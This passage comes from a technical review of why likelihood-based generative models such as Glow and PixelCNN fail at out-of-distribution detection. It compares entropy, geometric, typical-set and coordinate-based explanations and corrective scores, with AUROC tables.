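Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the terms for image datasets, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Figures published by Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If a Glow fits its training dataset well, the BPD it gives that dataset approximates the dataset's entropy. These values are 2.057 for SVHN, 3.464 for CIFAR-10 and 1.262 for MNIST. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN 2.389 BPD, so the misfit adds about 0.33 BPD.

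| Pair (ID → OOD) | Misfit on OOD data | Entropy difference | Total, in BPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | +0.33 | −1.41 | −1.08 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | +0.57 | −1.70 | −1.13 |

The totals are measured, but the split between the columns is approximate because no Glow model fits its data perfectly. In both pairs, the model fits the OOD data noticeably worse than a model trained on that data would. The threshold rule does not detect this because the difference in entropy is three to four times as large as the difference in fit.

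Kim and Yoon tried to change the entropy directly. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN images only and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC climbed steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once its standard deviation passed about 0.01, roughly two and a half of the 256 brightness levels. They also proved a lower bound on the gap for noise of variance σ² in n dimensions:

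E_ID[log p] − E_noisy OOD[log p] ≥ (n/2) · log(e^(2H(OOD)/n) + 2πeσ²) − H(ID) − KL(ID‖p)

The right side rises with σ. The experiment is consistent with the entropy explanation, but it does not separate the effect of entropy from that of misfit. CIFAR-10 photographs do not contain this kind of noise, so adding it probably also raises the misfit term, which the bound omits.

The identity also assumes that the two distributions cover the same region of the input space. If no SVHN image could occur among CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model would give SVHN zero density, KL(OOD‖p) would be infinite, and the inversion would vanish. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that, since nobody observes this, poor model fit may be part of the problem. They also point out that images probably lie on thin surfaces inside pixel space, in which case an ordinary density over all pixels does not exist and the identity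 does not directly apply.

### High density, almost no probability

A CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers high likelihoods, but its samples look like blurry animals and vehicles. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) start from this puzzle in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. How often a model generates images from a region depends on the region's probability, which is roughly its density times its volume. The model will therefore almost never generate images from a region with very high density if the region's volume is small enough.

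The Gaussian example already behaves this way. OOD inputs lie about 27.7 units from the centre and ID inputs about 55.4, and the log-density is 1,152 nats higher at the smaller distance. But halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², which lowers the log-volume by 2,129 nats. The two changes add up to −977 nats, and the chance that the model generates a point as close to the centre as a typical OOD input is below 1 in 10⁴²⁴.

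Kamkari and colleagues describe a different arrangement, using a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. One represents the ID data and is a flat sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The other is a thread, wide in only one direction, and the model assigns it a very small share δ of the total probability. The density is still higher at the thread's centre than at the sheet's whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, the density at the thread's centre is ten times higher, although only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

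The local intrinsic dimension (LID) at a point is the number of directions in which one can move from it without leaving the region where the model concentrates its probability. It is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread. MNIST's digits vary in fewer ways than FashionMNIST's clothes, so they have a lower LID, like the thread. A model trained on MNIST cannot make the opposite mistake of assigning high density to clothes without also generating images of them, because high density over a region with more dimensions would add up to a significant probability.

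Unlike the entropy account, this explanation treats the high density on SVHN as a probable error, because Kamkari and colleagues think it very plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap at all. Maximum-likelihood training does little to correct the error, since putting a millionth of the probability on that thin region lowers the log-likelihood of each training image by only about a millionth of a nat. The geometry explains how such an error can persist, but not why it occurs on house numbers in particular. In the accompanying essay *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox*, Kamkari calls the explanation complementary to work that blames network architectures for favouring fine local patterns found in all natural images.

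The 2024 paper also reports that images generated by the models themselves usually receive lower likelihoods than both the ID test images and the OOD images. Generated images follow the model's distribution by construction, so if they replace the ID data in the identity, KL(ID‖p) is zero apart from numerical error. OOD images can then score higher on average only if they have lower entropy than the generated images. The comparison with test images also points to a fitting error, because if generated images score below real ones on average, the model's distribution must have more entropy than its training data.

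### A test with two thresholds

The geometric account suggests a detector that classifies an input as in-distribution only if its log-likelihood and its LID are both above their thresholds. The detector rejects static for its low likelihood, and it rejects a digit shown to a FashionMNIST model for its low LID.

For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate LID from the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image. They count the singular values above a cut-off, since these values measure how much the map stretches each direction. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the input many times and collect the network's estimates of the gradient of the log-density. These gradients point back towards the surface on which the data lie, so counting the independent directions among them gives the number of directions that leave the surface. Subtracting that count from the total number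 of dimensions gives the LID. They set the cut-off using only training data, by matching their estimate to a standard one based on nearest neighbours.

| ID → OOD | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST → Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
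| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The sharp rise in AUROC on the strongly inverted pairs is good evidence that LID carries information that the likelihood lacks. But the figures overstate how well the test would perform in use. With two thresholds, many different settings give the same false-alarm rate, and the reported area uses the best setting for each rate, which can't be found without OOD data. One of the settings also switches the LID threshold off, so by this measure the test can never do worse than the plain likelihood, and the unchanged last row is less impressive than it looks.

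In the row for Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the flow inverts the pair but the diffusion model does not. Each dataset's entropy is the same for both models, so the difference has to come from the KL terms. Simpler OOD data make an inversion possible, but whether it happens also depends on the model.

The main obstacle to wider use is the amount of computation required. Bomatter and colleagues note that computing the full matrix of derivatives is feasible for constrained flows such as Glow but takes too much computation for flow-matching models. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. Computing it takes about 3,072 derivative calculations, each running through every step of the solver, whereas the likelihood needs only a few random vectors per step. For a 256 × 256 image, the number of entries rises from 9.4 million to about 39 billion.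 The diffusion version avoids this matrix, but the network has to process more noised copies of the input than there are numbers in the image.

### Where a flow sends simple images

To explain why unfamiliar images can get a higher likelihood, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) hypothesize in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* that normalizing flows send simple images to the densest part of the noise space, near the origin, whether or not the images resemble the training data. They define an image's complexity as its size in bits after lossless JPEG2000 compression, divided by the number of values in the image.

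Osada and colleagues tested this with images of controlled complexity. They averaged random noise over blocks of increasing size, up to a single flat colour, and blurred CIFAR-10 photographs or added noise to them. They passed the images through five kinds of flow trained on CIFAR-10. In all ten combinations of flow and image set, the noise vector z moved closer to the origin as complexity fell. In the three flows with a variable volume term, that term also rose. Both parts of the log-likelihood are therefore higher for simpler images. On these grounds, Osada and colleagues object to the earlier variance analysis, which implicitly treats the two parts as stable across datasets even though they differ considerably.

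Their theoretical argument is weaker than their measurements. It rests on the inequality

(ε²/L²) · (1 − P) ≤ C₁ · exp(complexity of x)

Here P is the probability of a ball of radius ε around z in the noise space, L limits how much the flow stretches distances there, and C₁ is a constant. When complexity falls, either P or L must eventually rise. A larger P would mean a denser location, and a larger L permits a larger volume term. Osada and colleagues derived the general form from experimental observations and proved a version of it only for Gaussian data. A small ball in 3,072 dimensions has a probability close to zero wherever it lies, so the inequality constrains L much more than P. The claim that simple images land near the origin depends on the experiments.

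Nearly all samples of a 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin. CIFAR-10 test images land at that distance, as they should, but so do SVHN images. Osada and colleagues suggest that SVHN images' unfamiliarity pushes them outwards, their simplicity pulls them inwards, and the two effects happen to cancel. Even simpler images do land closer to the origin, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody can observe where SVHN images would land if they were more complex.

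If complexity distorts the likelihood, a detector could account for it, for example by adding compressed size to the log-likelihood. Osada and colleagues instead keep the two separate. They fit a Gaussian mixture to pairs of complexity and latent log-density from the training images, then flag pairs that are improbable under it. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.91 against SVHN and 0.83 against CelebA. With Glow trained on SVHN, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.98. ResFlow did better when trained on CIFAR-10, with 0.94 against SVHN and above 0.99 against CelebA, but when trained on SVHN it fell to 0.66 against CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon's ResFlow reached 0.997 on that last pair with the plain likelihood. Kim and Yoon also tried a Gaussian-mixture score that combines several statistics and got only 0.41 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, so the strong CelebA result may depend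 on details of the set-up.

Osada and colleagues also report large gains for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, but the baseline in that comparison looks odd. They give the plain likelihood an AUROC of 0.83 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.02 for the reverse, the opposite of the usual pattern. It also scores almost zero on fine-grained noise, which should be the easiest case. A reversed sign would explain all three figures. Subtracting the first two from 1 gives 0.17 and 0.98, close to what other researchers find. If so, the mixture still corrects the failure on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but it does somewhat worse than the plain likelihood on the reverse, scoring 0.91 instead of 0.98.

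## Is the fault in the model or in the statistic?

A high likelihood on house numbers could be a fitting error or the correct value. If it is an error, a better density model would make the plain likelihood work for detection. If the true density of the ID data is also high there, improving the model won't help, and detection needs another statistic. Both explanations have defenders, and Bomatter and colleagues still presented both in 2026.

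### Samples that avoid the peak

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that thresholding the density is the mistake. In high dimensions, samples rarely come from the densest region of a distribution. In the earlier Gaussian example, the ID density is highest at the centre, but nearly all ID samples lie in a thin shell about 55.4 units away. If the centre is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density even though no sample looks grey.

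The shell is this Gaussian's typical set, the set of inputs whose log-density is close to the average. For a single input x and a small tolerance ε, the condition is

|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε

where H(p) is the entropy. For a Gaussian in d dimensions with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this becomes ½ · |‖x − μ‖²/σ² − d| ≤ ε, which describes a shell of radius σ√d. Information theory defines typical sets for long sequences of independent draws and proves that they contain nearly all the probability. An image is a single draw, so Nalisnick and colleagues let its thousands of pixel values play the part of the sequence. That would be exact only if the values were independent.

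According to the typical-set hypothesis, image models behave like this Gaussian, and images of house numbers lie where a CIFAR-10 model has high density but almost no probability. The evidence is a parallel case from a FashionMNIST model, where an all-black image had the highest density of any input the researchers had tried, but they never saw the model generate one. On this view, a detector should check whether an input's likelihood is typical, which is the idea behind the typicality test.

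Nalisnick and colleagues made this claim about the model's distribution. Later papers extended it to the true distribution of the data, and the dispute is about that extension.

### The case for blaming the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the true density of CIFAR-10 is not high on house numbers. A perfect model could assign house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images only if CIFAR-10's source could produce house numbers. The supports of the two distributions, the regions where their densities are positive, would then overlap. The researchers find this implausible, since nobody would expect a house number from that source even in an unlimited number of draws. If the supports are disjoint, a perfect model gives every house number a density of zero, and the plain likelihood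 detects them all. They concede that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint.

They also object that if the supports overlap, no score can separate the two datasets without any error. This is true, but it is a weak objection. In the Gaussian example of the previous section, the supports overlap completely, yet the distances from the centre cluster so tightly around 27.7 and 55.4 that a threshold between them would practically never misclassify a sample.

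When the two distributions overlap, a wrong model can also detect OOD inputs better than a perfect one. A model whose density is proportional to p_ID/p_OOD ranks inputs by the optimal ratio, which the true density generally does not. To demonstrate this, Zhang and colleagues treated a published Glow as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a smaller Glow on them. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 BPD against 3.45, but separated the generated images from CelebA slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. I would not count this result against the overlap explanation, because the true density need not be the best possible score.

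Their objection to the typical set itself is stronger. Take 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The sequence of 100 heads is about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 heads, but it lies outside the typical set. If we replace one of the 75-head sequences in the set with the all-heads sequence, the set stays the same size and becomes slightly more probable. Small size and high probability therefore don't distinguish the typical set from other sets. Preferring it requires a reason to expect OOD inputs to have unusual likelihoods, and that reason cannot come from the ID distribution.

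### How small an error is enough?

Zhang and colleagues show why a model's error about house numbers need not show up in its samples or its held-out likelihood. Suppose the ID data are uniform over a million items and there are 100 OOD items. A model that moves one ten-thousandth of its probability to the OOD items gives each of them 10⁻⁶, slightly more than each ID item has left. This inverts the ranking but lowers the average ID log-likelihood only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. For comparison, Glow's log-likelihoods for its training and test photographs differ by about 166 nats per image.

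The same thing can happen with images if house numbers occupy far less volume than photographs. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible because there are many more ways to arrange pixels into a textured pattern than into a smooth one.

The entropy identity of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 assigns a share δ of its probability to images distributed like SVHN. Then for every house number x,

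log p(x) ≥ log p_SVHN(x) + log δ

Going by Glow's figures, CIFAR-10's entropy exceeds SVHN's by about 1.41 BPD, or 3,000 nats per image. House numbers therefore keep the higher average likelihood as long as δ, their share of the model's samples, is above roughly 10⁻¹³⁰⁰. A share of 10⁻³⁰⁷ would produce Glow's misfit on SVHN, which is about 0.33 BPD or 707 nats. A share that small would explain why nobody finds house numbers among Glow's samples.

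This calculation applies whether or not the share is an error. If the process that collected CIFAR-10 included a stray house number once in 10¹³⁰⁰ images, a perfect model of that process would also show the inversion. People chose those photographs, and they make mistakes more often than that. The argument from disjoint supports holds only if the probability of a house number is zero, or so close to zero that we could not detect the difference from any data.

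Fitting the data more closely is therefore also a poor remedy, whichever side is right about the true density. As in the geometric account of Kamkari and colleagues, removing such a tiny share would raise the training likelihood by practically nothing, and reducing it from 10⁻³⁰⁷ to 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ would raise it even less. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) proves a related result: for any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, another density exists that agrees with the first on every training image and is as high as one likes on the OOD images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the model's behavior away from the training data depends on its inductive biases, the assumptions built into its architecture and training procedure.

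### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can do better than chance against every possible OOD distribution. The theorem applies to any score computed from a single input, even one that uses the exact ID density. It requires only that different inputs can share a score.

The proof constructs an OOD distribution that the given score cannot detect. It first samples a score value from the distribution of scores on ID inputs. It then samples an input from those with that score, using different proportions from those in the ID data. The resulting inputs are distributed differently from ID inputs, but their scores have the same distribution, so every threshold flags the same share of ID and OOD inputs and the AUROC is 0.5.

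One of their examples for the plain likelihood starts from a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and moves each sample around its circle, centred on the origin, until it lies on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. This changes neither the sample's distance from the origin nor its log-density, so even a perfect model cannot tell the two distributions apart by likelihood. The typicality test fails too, since it also uses only log p(x). The score |x₁ − x₂| would catch every OOD input here, because it is zero on the diagonal and almost never zero for samples from the original Gaussian, but it would fail on some other distribution.

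Unlike the theorem by Fang and colleagues mentioned earlier, which concerns what a method can learn from ID data, this one applies even when there is nothing left to learn. It applies to every other score too, so it is not an argument against the likelihood in particular. But it does make a claim about the best score incomplete without a list of the OOD inputs that matter.

### Densities depend on coordinates

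Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give another argument against the statistic. They hold that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an input should not change when the inputs are expressed in other coordinates without losing information. A classifier meets this standard because the correct label stays the same under such a change, but a density does not. By the change-of-variables formula that flows use, if an invertible map f sends x to z, the density at z is the density at x divided by |det ∂f/∂x|, so the density falls wherever f spreads points apart.

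A simple example maps a one-dimensional input x through its own cumulative distribution function, F(x), which is the share of ID inputs below x. This change of variables divides the density by the derivative of F, which is p_ID(x), so the new density is p_ID(x)/p_ID(x) = 1 everywhere. With standard normal data, x = 0 becomes 0.5 and x = 4 becomes 0.99997. Both points now have density 1, although the original density at x = 0 was nearly 3,000 times that at x = 4. The likelihood can no longer be used to rank inputs, yet no information is lost, because inverting the map recovers x.

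The construction extends to many dimensions. Replacing each coordinate with the value of its cumulative distribution function, conditional on the coordinates before it, makes the data uniform over a cube. In the new coordinates, every input also passes the typicality test, because every log-density equals the average.

Le Lan and Dinh go further than making all densities equal. Stretching a single coordinate by a factor p_ID(x)/s(x) can turn the density into almost any chosen positive score s(x), including one that reverses the original ranking. Fixing the distribution in advance does not prevent this. In two or more dimensions, twisting a small region that contains two chosen points can swap their densities while leaving a standard Gaussian unchanged.

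The typical-set hypothesis also depends on coordinates, because the mismatch between a Gaussian's samples and its density peak appears in Cartesian coordinates. If we use radius and angles instead, the density gains a factor of r^(d−1) and, as a function of radius, peaks at √(d−1), within the shell where the samples lie.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because the map divides both by the same factor:

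p_OOD(z) / p_ID(z) = [p_OOD(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|] / [p_ID(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|] = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

If ID inputs are standard normal and OOD inputs are normal with mean 2 and variance 1, then at x = 2 the OOD density is 0.399 and the ID density is 0.054, a ratio of 7.4. After mapping through F, the OOD density is 7.4 and the ID density is 1, so the ratio is unchanged. Using the ratio requires someone to specify the second density. Using the likelihood alone makes this choice implicitly, because it assumes a background that is uniform only in the coordinates in which the data are given.

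### What the coordinate argument leaves standing

These maps are artificial, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that practitioners rarely design inputs to mislead a detector. They reply that ordinary pixels also depend on arbitrary decisions about sensors, processing and downsampling. They illustrate this with an image of 15,625 random pixels. Most are near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. People would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the near-black colours are spread over a thousand times more colour space than the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001, and the likelihood flags only the grey pixels. This result is defensible, since the grey pixels are the rarest, but the example shows that people draw on something other than density when they judge what is odd.

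Zhang and colleagues object that a reparametrization cannot turn a density of zero into a positive one, so if OOD inputs lie outside the ID support, a perfect model detects them in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise on the images makes the supports overlap. That is correct, but the density in the overlap would be too low to matter. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and an image differs from every possible photograph by 0.1 per pixel value. Its log-density would be more than 100,000 nats lower than a noisy photograph's. Noise alone would therefore not cause an inversion, though an occasional house number among the ID images could.

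The argument also applies less directly to discrete data. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and renaming the values does not change their probabilities. PixelCNN shows the inversion anyway, so a change of coordinates in the strict sense cannot be the whole explanation. Le Lan and Dinh point out that discrete data involves a similar choice about which inputs count as distinct, for instance when splitting text into tokens.

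### Changing the model and keeping the score

If inductive biases decide what happens away from the training data, changing the architecture should change detection. Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside RealNVP, a flow built from coupling layers like Glow's. With t for the predicted shift and s for the logarithm of the scale, each layer updates half of the pixel values:

x_change → (x_change + t) · exp(s)

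The log-likelihood includes the sum of the s values, so larger values raise it. But they also push the output away from the origin, which lowers its Gaussian density, unless x_change + t is already close to zero. The model therefore assigns high likelihood to images whose changed pixels the network can predict from the others. In the standard design, the two halves alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, and each pixel's neighbours predict it well. A network trained only on clothing can also predict the pixels of handwritten digits from their neighbours.

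Kirichenko and colleagues then made each layer predict the bottom half of the image from the top half, or the reverse, so that it could not rely on neighbouring pixels. The first layer did badly, as expected, but later layers reconstructed even MNIST digits almost perfectly. The network had never seen a digit, so it could not have guessed the missing half. Their explanation is that an earlier layer had encoded information about one half in the other, where the next layer could use it.

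Blocking both shortcuts helped. One repair splits the image into quadrants and predicts each from the one before, so information has to pass through several layers before it returns. Another forces the prediction network's signal through a narrow bottleneck. With either change, a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. When trained on CelebA, the bottlenecked flow still gave SVHN slightly higher likelihoods than faces, and the quadrant design gave the two about the same likelihoods. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but the repairs don't remove the inversion in general.

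Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, found that the training data had little effect on how Glow ranked images by likelihood. They trained Glow separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a broad collection of 80 million small web images. When the models ranked the same images, the rank correlation was above 0.96 for every pair. A Glow trained only on 8 × 8 patches produced almost the same ranking as the full model. Even a crude score, based on how far each pixel differs from the mean of its neighbours, had a correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods.

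In another test, they combined the amplitudes of one image's Fourier transform, which describe how much fine and coarse variation the image has, with the phases of another's, which carry most of its recognisable content. The mixture's likelihood correlated strongly with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes (above 0.8) and hardly at all with that of the image that supplied the phases (below 0.05).

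Convolutional layers process small neighbourhoods of pixels, so Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with fully connected ones. This raised the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 0.15 to 0.81. The dataset pair and the score stayed the same, so the improvement came from the model. But the new model fitted its own data much worse, at 4.8 BPD instead of 2.9, so a higher held-out likelihood evidently doesn't make a model better at detection.

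The fault can also lie in summing the log-likelihood contributions from every stage of a model. Glow outputs its noise vector in three stages, and the last carries the most information about objects but contributes little to the total. Schirrmeister and colleagues used only that stage's contribution as the score, which raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.09 to 0.93 with the same trained model. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose only from 0.52 to 0.60.

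One can also change the flow's prior, the distribution it maps data onto. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that a standard Gaussian has a single peak, while many datasets form separate clusters. A continuous invertible map cannot split one connected region into several, so it leaves some density connecting the clusters. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, OOD points placed between them received an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of the ID data. With a prior made of two separated Gaussians, the OOD average fell to −40.11.

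On images, Kamoi and Kobayashi assigned each class or cluster its own peak before training. With only trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST as training data, both a VAE and Glow then gave digits lower likelihood than clothing. Training a single-peak model on just one of the two classes did not lower the likelihood of digits nearly as much, so the gain does not come merely from giving each peak simpler data. The method scaled poorly to CIFAR-10, where even single classes were too varied. Kamoi and Kobayashi instead used one cluster from each of two classes, but Glow still became only slightly better at distinguishing these images from SVHN.

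A model can also be trained explicitly to reject certain data. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST and lower that of MNIST. This raised the AUROC from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of FashionMNIST fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The architecture can therefore represent a density that both fits FashionMNIST well and separates it from MNIST, but ordinary training does not produce one. Training a model to reject one dataset does not reliably make it reject others. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on CIFAR-10 to reject CelebA, it still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

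Results from newer density models are hard to use as evidence on this question if the score also changes. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains in OOD detection for a new type of diffusion model, but it scores images with the typicality test. The gains therefore do not show whether a better model would fix the plain likelihood's failures at OOD detection.

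### Do partly trained models detect as well?

If poor fit caused the failures, longer training should help. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, trained Glow on several image datasets and compared detection early in training with detection at the end. For colour images, training ended after 250 epochs (passes through the data). Their main score uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each layer's weights, rather than the likelihood itself, and flags inputs whose gradient sizes are unusual for ID data.

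| ID → OOD | Partly trained for | AUROC, partly trained | AUROC, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 10 epochs | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 100 epochs | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet | 100 epochs | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 50 epochs | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| ImageNet → SVHN | 40 epochs | 0.895 | 0.999 |

Partly trained models mostly matched the finished ones and sometimes beat them, with clear exceptions. Each figure is based on 1,000 images per dataset, so differences in the third decimal place mean little. The best stopping point varied from the first epoch to the 150th, depending on the dataset and on whether the detector judged one image or five at a time. Someone without OOD data would have no obvious way to choose the stopping point.

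Montazeran and Köthe give one comparison for the plain likelihood, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and German traffic signs as the OOD data. The AUROC was 0.631 after 50 epochs and 0.550 at the end of training. Early stopping does not undo the inversion on house numbers (SVHN), though, because the likelihood curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 never crossed during training in the original 2018 experiments.

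The paper attributes the results to ID and OOD scores overlapping more as training proceeds, and cites Zhang and colleagues' argument that a wrong model can detect OOD data better than a perfect one. That argument shows that such a model exists, but not that early stopping finds it. The results support a narrower practical conclusion, that held-out likelihood and sample quality are unreliable guides to which checkpoint detects best. They also give less reason to expect that ordinary progress in density modelling will fix plain likelihood as a detection score.

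### Which failures does each side explain?

Blurred photographs are the clearest case against the statistic. A source of small photographs can produce blurred ones, so their true density is positive and probably high. A better model should also give them high density, so the plain likelihood should still score an AUROC of roughly 0.20, the value Bomatter and colleagues measured for Gaussian blur. The same applies to any OOD data concentrated in a dense part of the ID distribution, as in the Gaussian examples.

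Misestimation better explains results that change with the architecture. FashionMNIST and MNIST have the same true densities regardless of the network, so a jump from 0.15 to 0.81 after replacing the convolutions must come from how the model fits the data. The near-identical rankings from models trained on photographs and on house numbers also suggest misestimation, because two accurate models of such different sources should disagree much more about which images are likely.

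The coordinate argument explains why no guarantee is possible without an assumption about the OOD inputs, but it does not predict which dataset pairs will fail. The case that started the dispute, in which models trained on CIFAR-10 are tested on house numbers, remains undecided. Networks that favour images with predictable neighbouring pixels give house numbers a high density, which may well be an error. But to rank house numbers below CIFAR-10 images, a model would have to give them a total probability below about one in 10¹³⁰⁰, and no set of ID images can show whether the true probability is that low.

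## What do corrections computed from the same model gain and lose?

Someone with a trained density model can change the score without knowing whether the model or the statistic is at fault. The complexity score, the typicality test and density-of-states estimation need only the model's outputs and in-distribution data, so they keep most of the plain likelihood's simplicity.

### Subtracting the file size

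Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that an image model's likelihood mostly tracks how simple the image is. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, computed log-likelihoods for images from twelve datasets, and compressed the same images with ordinary lossless formats. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood ranged from −0.90 to −0.96. Compressed size alone detected SVHN about as badly as Glow's likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083.

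Their score removes the part that the two measures share:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits, without its header, divided by the number of values in the image. The first term is also in bits per value, and the rule flags inputs with high S. Glow averages 3.46 BPD on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on SVHN. If the CIFAR-10 photographs compress to 4.5 bits per value and the SVHN house numbers to 2.9, then S is −1.04 for the photographs and −0.51 for the house numbers, so the house numbers correctly score higher.

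The score is also a likelihood ratio. A lossless compressor is implicitly a density model, because a file of k bits corresponds to a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. The compressor takes the place of the unknown p_OOD in the optimal ratio of p_OOD to p_ID. For images this is more plausible than a uniform density, since image formats are designed for pictures rather than static. Serrà and colleagues point out that zero would then be a natural threshold, but they used S only to rank inputs. In the example above, a threshold of zero would accept every input, because a learned model can encode images in fewer bits than a general file format, even images it was not trained on.

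The entropy identity of the earlier section shows what S measures. Write p₀ for the compressor's implicit density. The entropies of both datasets cancel, which leaves

E_OOD[S] − E_ID[S] = [KL(OOD‖p) − KL(ID‖p)] − [KL(OOD‖p₀) − KL(ID‖p₀)]

in bits. The first bracket is the model's extra misfit on the OOD data, and the second is the compressor's. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the misfit on SVHN came to roughly 0.33 BPD, so that is about all the score has to work with. A compressor that wastes 0.33 bits per value more on house numbers than on photographs would use it up.

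Results therefore depend on the file format. Serrà and colleagues tried PNG, JPEG2000 and a newer format called FLIF with the same Glow models.

| ID → OOD | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

They describe the score as parameter-free, but in the first row, detection can be at chance or near-perfect depending on the compression format. To choose a format without OOD data, they suggest using whichever compressor gives the smallest file for each image, which was nearly always FLIF.

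Two other results in the paper look better than they are because the ID scores come from the training images. With Glow and FLIF, CIFAR-10's own test images reach an AUROC of 0.618 against the training images, when it should be 0.5. The 0.736 for CIFAR-100 must therefore partly reflect that the images are new, regardless of their content. With PixelCNN++, the CIFAR-10 test images reach 0.514, which is closer to 0.5, but CIFAR-100 reaches only 0.535.

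The paper also reports that larger models do better, with the score on SVHN rising from 0.783 to 0.950 when Glow doubles in depth. That comparison probably mixes two compressors. It is labelled PNG, but its figures for the deepest Glow match those given elsewhere for FLIF. The deepest Glow with PNG scores 0.787, so the extra depth probably made almost no difference.

Serrà and colleagues trained only on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. When Osada and colleagues used SVHN as the ID data, the complexity score with Glow fell to 0.08 against CIFAR-10 and 0.04 against CelebA, where the plain likelihood normally does very well. Photographs are more complex than house numbers, so a model trained on SVHN already uses more bits to encode them, as the threshold rule requires. Their files are also larger, and S subtracts that difference from a gap that needed no correction. If file size grows faster than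 the model's code length, the order flips. Combining a log-likelihood in nats with a file size in bits makes this more likely, because it gives complexity 44% too much weight.

### Flagging both tails

The typicality test responds to high likelihoods without asking what causes them. Nalisnick and colleagues designed it for a batch of M inputs that all come from one source:

ε̂ = | (1/M) · Σ −log p(xₘ) − Ĥ |

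Ĥ estimates the model's entropy as the average of −log p over the training set. Averaging over images generated by the model would be closer to the theory, but it made detection markedly worse. To set the threshold, the researchers draw many batches of size M from held-out ID data, compute ε̂ for each, and take the 99th percentile.

Averaging the log-likelihood over a batch of M inputs shrinks its random spread by a factor of √M but leaves any systematic shift intact, so a shift is easy to detect in a large batch. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged 14% of MNIST pairs and all batches of ten. Batching helps only if somebody knows that the inputs come from the same source. A hospital that receives one misfiled X-ray among a thousand correct ones has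 to test each image separately (M = 1).

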